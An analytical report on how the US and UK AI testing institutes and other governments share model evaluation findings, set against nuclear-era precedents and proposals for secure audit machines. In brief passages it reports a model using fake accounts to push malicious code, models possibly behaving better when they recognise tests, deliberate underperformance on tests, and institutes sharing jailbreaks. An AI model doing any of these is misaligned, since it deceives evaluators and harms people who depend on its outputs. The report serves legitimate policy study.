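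American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but British testers apparently still lacked it more than three weeks later. That delay is hard to explain if Washington only wanted to test the model first. Testing takes days or weeks, while the software repairs needed to secure American systems could take months. The official's account included both conditions, and it is not clear which one the companies were supposed to wait for.

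Before the White House's request became public, British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they thought were falling into line with the Trump administration. Politico later reported that the White House had asked for the restriction, which supports the officials' view that the companies were following the administration. "Protectionist" fits the restriction less well, because the UK institute doesn't sell AI or compete with American companies. The word better describes the lists of early customers, which gave American businesses a head start over foreign ones in using the new models to find flaws in their own software.

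Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, offered a broader explanation. McBride thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride expected this to continue and called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". This explanation fits the official's remark about American companies better than it fits the reversal a month later, although one concession doesn't refute a prediction about the coming years.

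The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The two governments were arguing about online safety rules, which were holding up the technology deal. But the official quoted by Politico gave other reasons for the request, and the reporting does not link it to that dispute.

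The Next Web initially suggested that the withholding of one model might be a single decision by Anthropic rather than a policy, especially as the institute had just tested Astra. It proposed using the company's next launch to test this explanation. The suggestion was reasonable at the time, but Politico's report then made it much less likely that Anthropic had acted alone.

### Models were withheld, but were results?

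The White House asked companies not to share models with the UK institute. The accounts by Reuters, Stan and Kelly all concern the companies' dealings with that institute, and none reports that the American and British institutes stopped sending each other results. The Reuters story on the reversal, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), is also about developers giving models to Britain.

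Headlines about a "ban" don't distinguish between access to models and the sharing of test results. The US government could have stopped companies from giving models to British testers while still letting the two institutes exchange results. For instance, the US institute could have tested Mythos 5.1 and, with Anthropic's agreement, sent the British institute a summary of the dangers it found.

There is no confirmation that the US and UK institutes were still sharing test findings in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said the UK institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners", but this refers to companies and does not mention the Americans. The December cryptography warning went to the National Cyber Security Centre, so it is poor evidence about the two AI institutes in September.

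The official's reasoning would justify withholding detailed findings, but not general warnings. If Washington wanted to repair American systems before telling anyone else how to attack them, it would have been odd to withhold the model and then send over a list of the flaws it had found. A general warning, such as a severity score, would help British defenders prepare without showing anybody what to attack. Everything officials told the press is consistent with sharing only warnings, sharing all the findings, or sharing nothing.

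Even if the exchange of findings continued, the loss of access would have weakened it. In 2024 the UK institute contributed test results and a private jailbreak, which it could produce only because it had access to the models. Without Mythos 5.1, it could not offer the Americans its own findings on the unrestricted version. The Americans could still have shared their results, but they would have had less reason to, since they would have received little in return.

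### The British response

The British government avoided criticising anyone in public. The Cabinet Office cited the Astra test as proof that cooperation with the industry continued, and a spokesperson told ITPro that "no country can tackle" these risks alone. Officials seem to have been franker in private when they spoke to the Financial Times.

This restraint is understandable because the government had few other options. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving the UK institute the power to demand a model would take legislation. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

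A British law requiring a test before a model could be sold in Britain would help against a reluctant company, but much less against the US government. If Washington issued an export order like the one in June, the company could not lawfully hand the model over and would probably keep it out of the British market, so the UK institute would still have no model to test. The law might strengthen Britain's position in a milder case like September's, when Washington had only made a request, because the company could answer that it had a legal duty.

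On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which relays the report, describes the original request as an order, whereas Politico wrote "asked". The difference matters because the June directive was an actual order. Politico had not named Google DeepMind. The request may have reached more companies than Politico named, or the Telegraph may have just listed the main developers.

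Butcher gives lobbying as the only specific cause, an explanation that suits the British government, whose minister was due to speak on AI security in London the next day. Butcher does not explain why the Americans agreed. They may have decided that the delay was depriving them of useful test results, concluded that the systems they worried about were now safe enough, or wanted to remove a source of tension between the two governments. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

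Reuters saw the change as part of a softer line on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a firmer demand than he had previously favoured. The timing fits Reuters' interpretation, but it is weak evidence about the motive, because a government can be stricter with its own companies without being more generous to its allies.

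The British measures that followed left the institute dependent on goodwill. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to argue that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves and to announce amendments to a cybersecurity bill. The amendments would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Butcher does not mention any power for the institute to require access to a model.

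### After the reversal

The Straits Times reported that developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The new position allowed this but did not require it, so each company still had to decide for itself. American testers could also still go first, as long as they finished before the release. The reversal came too late for British testers to examine Mythos 5.1 before deployment, because the model had already been in use for 40 days.

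The UK institute seems to have been working with newer Claude models soon afterwards. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (24 October 2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested. The institute could have reached its view using models that were already on sale, so this doesn't prove that its early access had been restored.

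The new frontier models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 are a better test, because the White House had lifted its objection by then. Whether the UK institute tested those models before release is unconfirmed. The safety documents that developers publish with each model are a good place to check, since Anthropic and OpenAI both used them to disclose the institutes' tests in 2024.

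## What do the institutes share with other governments?

The two institutes are closer to each other than to the other governments they work with. The public evidence, which is mostly British, suggests that these other partners generally receive less material, and less sensitive material, as expected if trust decides what a government shares. But trust isn't the only reason, and the terms Britain agreed with Canada in October 2026 are a partial exception.

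### The International Network

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This led to a network that, according to the Australian Department of Industry, has existed since November 2024. The network's ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

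The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done, and describes a narrower job. The members now mainly try to agree on how to test models, which is much easier in a group of ten than sharing the results.

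In February 2026, the network's members published their first product under the new name, a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced it on the American side. In July the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Company leaders and civil society groups attended, so at least part of the meeting was unsuitable for sharing secrets. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members showed each other their testing tools, discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents, and completed their first joint guidance.

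That guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It advises testers to grade every model by the same rules, though they may need to word the questions differently for different models, because a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model can do. It also advises them to record each change and its effect on the score. Following this advice would make scores from Japan and Kenya easier to compare.

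The guidance leaves out safeguard tests, tests of agents, assessments that need a subject expert, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with, for example, an internet search. It also leaves out how to write new tests and how to interpret results. Most of the sensitive findings come from these areas. The ten governments published the guidance together for outside evaluators, many of them new to the work, and they plan to turn to agents next, so the omissions are very little evidence of what they tell each other in private.

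A separate post by the Canadian institute also covers only what evaluators should publish. According to UK AISI's summary, it recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with what testers learn from jailbreaks.

### The Network's joint tests

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. All three were more about how to test than about what any model could do.

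In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already released for anyone to download. The testers examined subjects that are not dangerous: the model's general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a given document. Their main published lesson was that small differences in method can noticeably change a score. In the same week, the American and British institutes published their much more sensitive pre-release tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

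In February 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automatic graders did not always agree with human reviewers. This exercise is probably the best example of something a wide network can do and two English-speaking allies can't, since it needed people who could judge answers in languages such as Telugu. The participants published their findings in some detail, which carried little risk because anyone could already download and attack both models.

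The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents and three risks, which UK AISI lists as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants ran tasks from public test sets on both open and closed models. They focused more on problems of method, such as how to judge an agent that takes many steps to finish a task, than on the scores.

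The cybersecurity part came closest to a dangerous-capability result, since hacking is among the institutes' main worries. But the tasks were public, and anyone with access to the same models could have repeated the tests. None of the three exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model, a test of help with biological weapons, or a private jailbreak like the one the UK institute gave the Americans in 2024. UK AISI's blog, which announced the third exercise, had listed no later one by late October 2026, though another member might have published one.

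On 23 July 2026 the UK institute published its account of the Seoul meeting, along with guidance on method that it had written with nine partners. The same day it published, with one partner, the Kimi K3 assessment, which contained results on a new model's hacking ability. Canada, Australia and Japan could presumably read those results only when the public could.

There are explanations for this besides distrust, and ten governments would probably share less than two even if they trusted each other completely. A developer that lets two governments discuss its unreleased model might well refuse to let ten do so, since each has its own freedom-of-information law and officials who might leak information. The EU is a special difficulty because its AI Office, which represents it in the Network, also enforces the EU's AI Act. A company that volunteers for a test in London has little reason to let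 the results reach a regulator that can fine it. Private test questions also become less secure with every institute that holds a copy, and the Network's own guidance recommends keeping questions private. Finally, several members have few findings of their own on unreleased models to offer in return.

### Canada

Britain and Canada announced an AI safety partnership in May 2024, a month after the American memorandum. They renewed it on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported that Washington had restored British access to new models. The timing doesn't establish that the renewal was insurance against another American restriction. Governments rarely negotiate such terms in two days, and neither government described the renewal that way.

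The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the terms in a news story, which is even less formal than the published summary of the 2024 US–UK memorandum but more specific about sensitive material. The UK and Canada plan to improve their information-sharing arrangements, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The memorandum's summary names no channel, although Herbie Bradley considers the Five Eyes the basis of the US–UK partnership too.

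The meaning of "sensitive reporting" is unclear. In intelligence work, reporting usually means finished reports about threats, such as a warning that criminals have begun using a particular model to write malware. The two countries already worked together on such warnings, and in June 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity partners jointly urged organisations to act on the risk from AI. A transcript of a model giving useful advice about a pathogen could travel through the same channel, but the announcement doesn't show that anyone intends to send one.

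The Canadian terms are weaker on testing. In 2024 the American and British institutes intended to carry out at least one joint testing exercise, while Britain and Canada have agreed only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". Both texts propose only to explore staff exchanges. The Canadian text adds "regular exchanges" on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and test methods. Regular meetings may be more useful than a broad promise to share everything, because someone has to prepare for them. The Cabinet Office doesn't repeat the memorandum's legal and contractual limits, but these would apply anyway.

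Those limits could matter more for Canada than for the United States. The UK institute's most valuable findings are about American models, so how much it can share with the Canadian government depends partly on the US government and American AI developers.

The UK institute's other arrangements appear to go less far. UK AISI says its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. It describes a June 2026 joint statement with Germany as a collaboration to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. Australia and Canada both belong to the Five Eyes, so membership alone doesn't explain the difference in wording. Australian officials could presumably use the same secure channels without announcing it.

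### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers. It produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as testing protocols and stress-test results, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also recognised that the International Network could help make methods and results comparable between countries.

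Each government or company decides which of its findings are sensitive, and the declaration contains no arrangement for sharing those in confidence.

The signed text covers urgent warnings. Macron said afterwards that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, one of them better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. The text's wording is more cautious. Its heading commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but under it the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and "precursor signals of serious harm". They would also explore whether a new mechanism for this would help.

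Unlike a test finding, an incident alert reports something that has already happened, and it can be useful without details of how it happened. A test showing that a new model's safeguards fail could count as a precursor signal, but the declaration does not oblige governments to treat it as one.

It is unclear exactly who signed the declaration, because two government lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands published a list the next morning with nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omitted one company, Sakana AI, without explanation.

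The lists most likely differ because the Dutch one is newer. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, and its text lacks the word "verification" in a passage where both the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) have it, so Canada seems to have published an earlier draft. However, the Dutch page dates all nine signatures to 9 November, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six states on the evening of 10 November. Britain probably signed, though 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms only that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, joined the call, which he could have done without signing anything.

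Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. A British promise to share alerts with the other signatories would therefore not cover the American government. Some of the most important American developers have made the same promise, so they could in principle alert the French or Canadian government directly about one of their own models.

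### China

There is no public sign that either institute has exchanged test findings with a Chinese counterpart, though officials or scientists may have met without announcing it. China has no obvious counterpart. The closest is probably the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes that began work in 2025, which is quite unlike a government testing laboratory.

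The contact on record was at a higher political level and concerned incidents. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The Americans also wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* (The Jerusalem Post) reported that they had suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information.

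Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the dialogue would meet by November. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither statement, as quoted there, mentions test results, model access or the US institute.

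Whether the November round took place is unconfirmed. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, the notice for a discussion on 23 November, describes the two countries as moving forward with both the dialogue and the channel. That could mean anything from having a working telephone line to having only proposed dates.

Even so, the agreement suggests that governments do not always share less with those they trust less. The United States has agreed to set up an incident channel with its main rival, but it did not join several of its allies in signing a declaration on sharing alerts. Governments seem to want findings from a close ally, methods from a wide group, and a warning from a rival before an accident is mistaken for an attack.

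In the table below, "documented" means that at least one such exchange is public knowledge, and "intention" means that the governments have said they plan one. Each column covers only that group's arrangements. The memorandum's general clause on sharing information counts as an intention.

| Material | US–UK | UK–Canada | International Network | Paris Call signatories | US–China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
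| Test methods | Documented | Intention | Documented | Intention | Unknown |
| Results on released models | Documented | Intention | Documented | Intention, if non-sensitive | Unknown |
| Results on unreleased models | Documented | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Working jailbreaks | Documented | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | Intention | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
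| Alerts about serious incidents | Intention | Intention | Unknown | Intention | Intention |

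## How have states exchanged dangerous technical information before?

Britain and the United States shared nuclear weapons secrets during the Second World War, stopped for twelve years, and then resumed. American and Russian scientists, whose governments trusted each other far less, looked for ways to answer questions about a weapon without revealing its design.

### Britain, America and the bomb

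At Quebec in August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt merged their countries' atomic weapons projects. Scientists working on the same part of the problem were to exchange results freely, while officials decided case by case what to share about the large production plants. Neither government could tell a third country anything about the work without the other's consent. Many leading British scientists joined the American project.

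A year later the two leaders agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the agreement did not bind later presidents. When a British representative raised it that June, the Americans could not find their copy.

In the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, Congress banned officials from giving "restricted data" on atomic energy to other countries, including allies. The maximum penalty was death. While Congress was debating the bill, Britain arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, and his arrest strengthened the case for secrecy.

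The ban was never total. In January 1948 the Americans agreed to limited technical exchanges in a bargain that also gave them access to uranium ore stored in Britain. *Public Law 235*, passed by the U.S. Congress in 1951, let officials share certain restricted data abroad if the president approved and a congressional committee was informed. Neither change allowed the sharing of weapon design information.

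When the full exchange resumed in 1958, the Americans had, if anything, more reason to worry about British security than in 1946, so trust doesn't explain why it resumed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, was exposed as a Soviet spy in 1950. Donald Maclean, a diplomat who had sat on the committee overseeing atomic cooperation, defected in 1951. In 1956 President Eisenhower withdrew an offer of submarine technology after a dispute partly about British security standards.

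Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, so keeping American designs secret no longer kept Britain from having such weapons. A month before the hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Americans fear that they were falling behind. Both changes led Eisenhower to ask Congress to relax the law.

Congress agreed, but allowed the government to exchange weapons data only with a nation that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. That condition is still in the U.S. Code, in *Access to Restricted Data* and the provisions printed with it. Britain was the only country that qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment.

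Within eight weeks, weapons scientists from the two countries met in Washington. The Americans described nine of their bomb designs and the British seven. At a second meeting in September, each team found that the other had solved problems it was still working on. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that Britain had gained two years of knowledge. American officials told Congress that some British advances would also be useful to the United States.

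The agreement is binding, and in 2024 the governments extended it indefinitely. Each government still decides for itself, after consulting the other, whether the other needs a particular weapons secret, so a treaty can leave the supplier with nearly as much discretion as the 2024 memorandum on AI does. The exchange has lasted partly because each country wanted what the other had.

The UK institute also has something to offer, since its testers find weaknesses that the Americans may have missed. But it cannot build its own frontier model to test, whereas Britain was able to build its own bomb when the Americans stopped helping. In 1958 the two governments also owned their weapon designs, so they did not need a company's permission to discuss them.

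AI test scores also go out of date faster than warhead designs, because a score loses much of its value once a better model appears. Anthropic and OpenAI released six models in the 40 days between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the news that Washington had restored British access. British engineers could adapt an American warhead years after its design, so the nuclear exchange was still useful when it resumed after twelve years.

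### An exchange that didn't stop

In March 1946, five months before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, the American and British signals-intelligence boards signed an agreement to share intercepted foreign communications and the results of codebreaking. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) describes the agreement as still the foundation of the two countries' cooperation. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

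Under the original text, the boards would exchange everything unless one asked to exclude a piece of work and the other agreed. This is nearly the reverse of the 1958 nuclear agreement, in which the supplier shares information only if it decides that the other side needs it.

The allies chose opposite policies on intelligence and atomic secrets in the same year. One reason may be that each intelligence service produced new material every day, so both would have lost something immediately if they had stopped sharing. In atomic research, the Americans were ahead, and as late as the early 1950s the responsible committee in Congress saw little to gain from the British. Secrecy probably also helped protect the intelligence agreement, since members of Congress could hardly campaign against something the public didn't know about.

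Intercepted messages, like AI test findings, can become useless within weeks, so a permanent channel suits both better than a new negotiation for each exchange. They differ in ownership, since no developer has a claim on an intercepted message.

### What nuclear inspectors may reveal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. Its inspectors visit sites that contain state and commercial secrets, and may come from countries the host distrusts.

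The standard terms for these inspections date from 1972, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints them. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the government's premises instead of taking copies away. The government can also object to a particular inspector, though repeated refusals can go to the agency's Board of Governors.

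The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. It can share information internally with the board and with staff who need it for their work, but only as much as the work requires. The board may publish summaries of the nuclear material under inspection if the states concerned agree.

Other governments therefore rely mainly on the agency's conclusion. If the board finds that inspectors can't verify that all the material is still in peaceful use, it may report this to member states and the United Nations. Rival governments then learn of the problem without receiving the plant's drawings.

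This system was possible even with private ownership. Under the rules of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, a company can ask for special protection for a sensitive document if it identifies the document and gives full reasons. Officials then weigh the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the agency.

Some of these practices would transfer easily to AI. Outside testers already tend to use models on the developer's own systems, much as IAEA inspectors read sensitive designs on site. But the IAEA has a right to inspect under a binding agreement, while the AI institutes depend on companies to give them access voluntarily.

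The agency also has an advantage that no AI inspector could have, because it can account for plutonium by weight. If a plant should contain 50 kilograms but has only 42, somebody has to explain the missing eight. But a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. A model's dangerous abilities are even harder to account for, because testers can miss an ability that nobody has tried to hide.

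### A yes-or-no question about a warhead

Verifying disarmament requires inspectors to get much closer to secret weapon designs. If a country promises to dismantle ten warheads, its rival needs to know that the sealed containers hold real warheads. Opening a container would confirm this but could also reveal how to build the weapon.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) defines an information barrier as a layer of electronics or software that hides the secret measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. In *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues (2001) specified a measurement system with such a barrier for a Russian plutonium store at Mayak. The system was to check whether a sealed container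 held plutonium, whether the plutonium was in metal form, whether there was enough of it, and whether it had the mix of isotopes typical of weapons.

The isotope measurement shows how such a device works. Bomb makers prefer plutonium with little plutonium-240 in it, and fuel from ordinary power reactors usually contains much more. The measurement would go roughly as follows:

1. The two governments agree on a threshold that is not secret. In this design, there may be at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, a ratio of 0.1.
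2. American inspectors check the machine before it measures anything secret. They study its circuits and software, swap some of its parts at random, and try it on ordinary plutonium with a screen connected so that they can follow the whole calculation.
3. With the screen disconnected, the Russian hosts put the sealed container in place.
4. A detector records the gamma rays coming from the container. Each isotope gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so the computer can calculate the ratio. Suppose it is 0.06. That figure is secret and stays inside the machine.
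5. The computer compares 0.06 with 0.1 and sends a signal through a filter that blocks everything except the answer. A green light comes on.
6. The machine erases the measurement. It also erases its secret data if it loses power or detects tampering.

The Americans learn that the ratio is no higher than 0.1, but not whether it is 0.06 or 0.03. The whole measurement must take no more than an hour and be precise enough to put the expected material's ratio at least three standard errors below 0.1. For a ratio of 0.06, the standard error can be at most about 0.013.

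A green light on all four measurements doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a plain lump of the right metal would also pass. The document is a specification for builders, so it is not evidence that anyone ever used the machine at Mayak.

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a simpler device that the two countries did build and try out. They designed it together because neither would have had much reason to trust a coloured light on a box designed by the other. Each country built a prototype, mostly from ordinary commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace a part, then take the removed part away and examine it.

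In a field exercise in June 2009, the countries switched roles. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium, so a mistake could not reveal a real weapon design. Both prototypes worked. A later paper, also called *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, reports that between 2010 and 2015 the partners adapted the device to measure the ratio of plutonium isotopes.

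Friendly scientists measuring a dummy had little reason to cheat. Between rivals, the hosts would worry that the machine secretly recorded their data, and the inspectors would worry that someone had rigged it to show a green light. Researchers have not fully solved this problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that the parts of a modern chip are too small for anyone to physically inspect them all. It proposes a simpler analogue circuit instead, which distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake. The parties would still have to agree beforehand on what to measure, for how long, and with which statistical test.

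### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that does this by comparing an object with a reference warhead that inspectors already believe to be real.

Their system sends a beam of neutrons through the object into detectors filled with tiny droplets. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, so the number of bubbles shows how many neutrons got through. Since a full set of counts would amount to an X-ray of the weapon, the hosts put bubbles in the detectors beforehand, choosing the number for each so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

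For example, the two sides might agree on a total of 1,200. The figures below are illustrative:

| Detector | Bubbles from the reference warhead | Bubbles added beforehand | Total with a genuine warhead | Total with a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| B | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| C | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,050 |

The inspectors see only the totals. If the warhead is genuine, every detector shows about 1,200, with random variation of about 35, the square root of 1,200. The inspectors could have predicted those totals before the test, so seeing them reveals nothing about the design. With the fake, the totals at detectors B and C differ from 1,200 by more than random variation would explain.

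The hosts could try to cheat by preparing the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, including the reference, and a mismatched object has a 10% chance of passing. The hosts' best strategy is to make the other nine objects fakes and prepare nine sets of detectors to match them. There is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors give the remaining set to the reference warhead. The hosts' total chance of escaping detection is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19%. A second, independent round would reduce it to about 4%.

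Cheating also puts the hosts' secrets at risk, because the totals reveal information unless the detectors and the object match. Philippe and colleagues tested the method with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Using seven detectors, they compared one matching pattern and four altered ones with the reference. In their experiment, the method could confirm an identical object and detect significant differences. The method hasn't been shown to work on a real weapon, and it depends on the reference warhead being genuine.

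### A protected machine for AI tests

An information barrier for AI would let a developer keep its model secret and a government keep its test questions secret, while giving both a result they could believe. *TRUCE* (2024) includes two ways to do this. A third party that both sides trust could run the test on its own computers, or the two sides could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't normally look into.

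*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working version of the second option. The protected machine starts from published software, and its chip signs a statement identifying exactly what is running. The developer and the tester each check this statement. The developer then sends its encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions and marking software.

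Only the protected machine can decrypt them. It runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases a single overall result. It also publishes a signed record containing fingerprints of the model and the test. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer can't pass the test with one model and later claim the result for another. Customers who use the model on a similar machine can check that it is the one that was tested.

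The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the Llama model in the International Network's first exercise. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. On one test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4%, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor. Much of that gap came from compressing the model to fit the protected machine's limited memory.

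The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Each attempt at the UK institute's simulated network attack can use up to 100 million tokens. The prototype would take about 20 months to write that many, although in practice the model reads many of them instead. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using suitable graphics processors could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price.

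Companies have since moved closer to practical systems. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft offers a service that runs language models in protected machines, and Anthropic has published a technical approach to the same problem. These systems are meant to protect models and customers' data in normal use. No government is publicly known to have used one to share a dangerous-capability result with another government, so that use remains a proposal.

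Rival governments would struggle to agree on a machine because both have to trust the maker of its chip. In this case that is Amazon, which a Chinese official would have obvious reasons not to trust. Running the test on several manufacturers' machines would make the result more believable, but each machine would need a copy of the secrets, and a flaw in any one could expose the model or the questions.

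Choosing a question worth answering is the harder problem. Unlike the ratio of isotopes in a piece of plutonium, a model's score depends on how it is measured, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. A model may also deliberately do badly if it recognises a test. A protected machine can prove that a particular model got a certain score, but not that the test brought out everything the model could do. It is also poorly suited to work in which human experts spend weeks searching for a new way past a model's safeguards.

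Repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a nearly exact score. If a rival could repeat the test with a different pass mark each time, seven answers would place a percentage score within about one point, because they have 128 possible combinations. The two sides would therefore need to fix the pass mark and limit the number of questions, as they would for a warhead.

A pass-or-fail result is most useful for checking a promise, such as a developer's commitment not to release a model above a certain level of hacking ability. It is much less useful to someone who has to defend against the model. Unlike a warhead inspector, who doesn't have to repair anything, a government that learns a model can break into hospital networks needs to know what to fix.

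### A warning without the method

A government can also send only a warning, like the part of an intelligence report below a tearline. This requires no new technology, but the recipient has to trust the sender. Close allies may accept that, but a rival might suspect that the warning was meant to damage a successful company or waste time on a search for a nonexistent weakness.

A protected machine could, in principle, support such a warning with evidence. The tester would load the secret attack, the developer would load the model, and the machine would output how many of 100 harmful requests the model answered. The recipient would know that the attack worked without seeing it. But the developer would have to cooperate, and both governments would have to accept the software that judged the answers. The proof would be outdated as soon as the developer changed its safeguards.

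### What could rivals work on together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the United States and China as its main example. It examines whether joint work could make AI more powerful in general, help one rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

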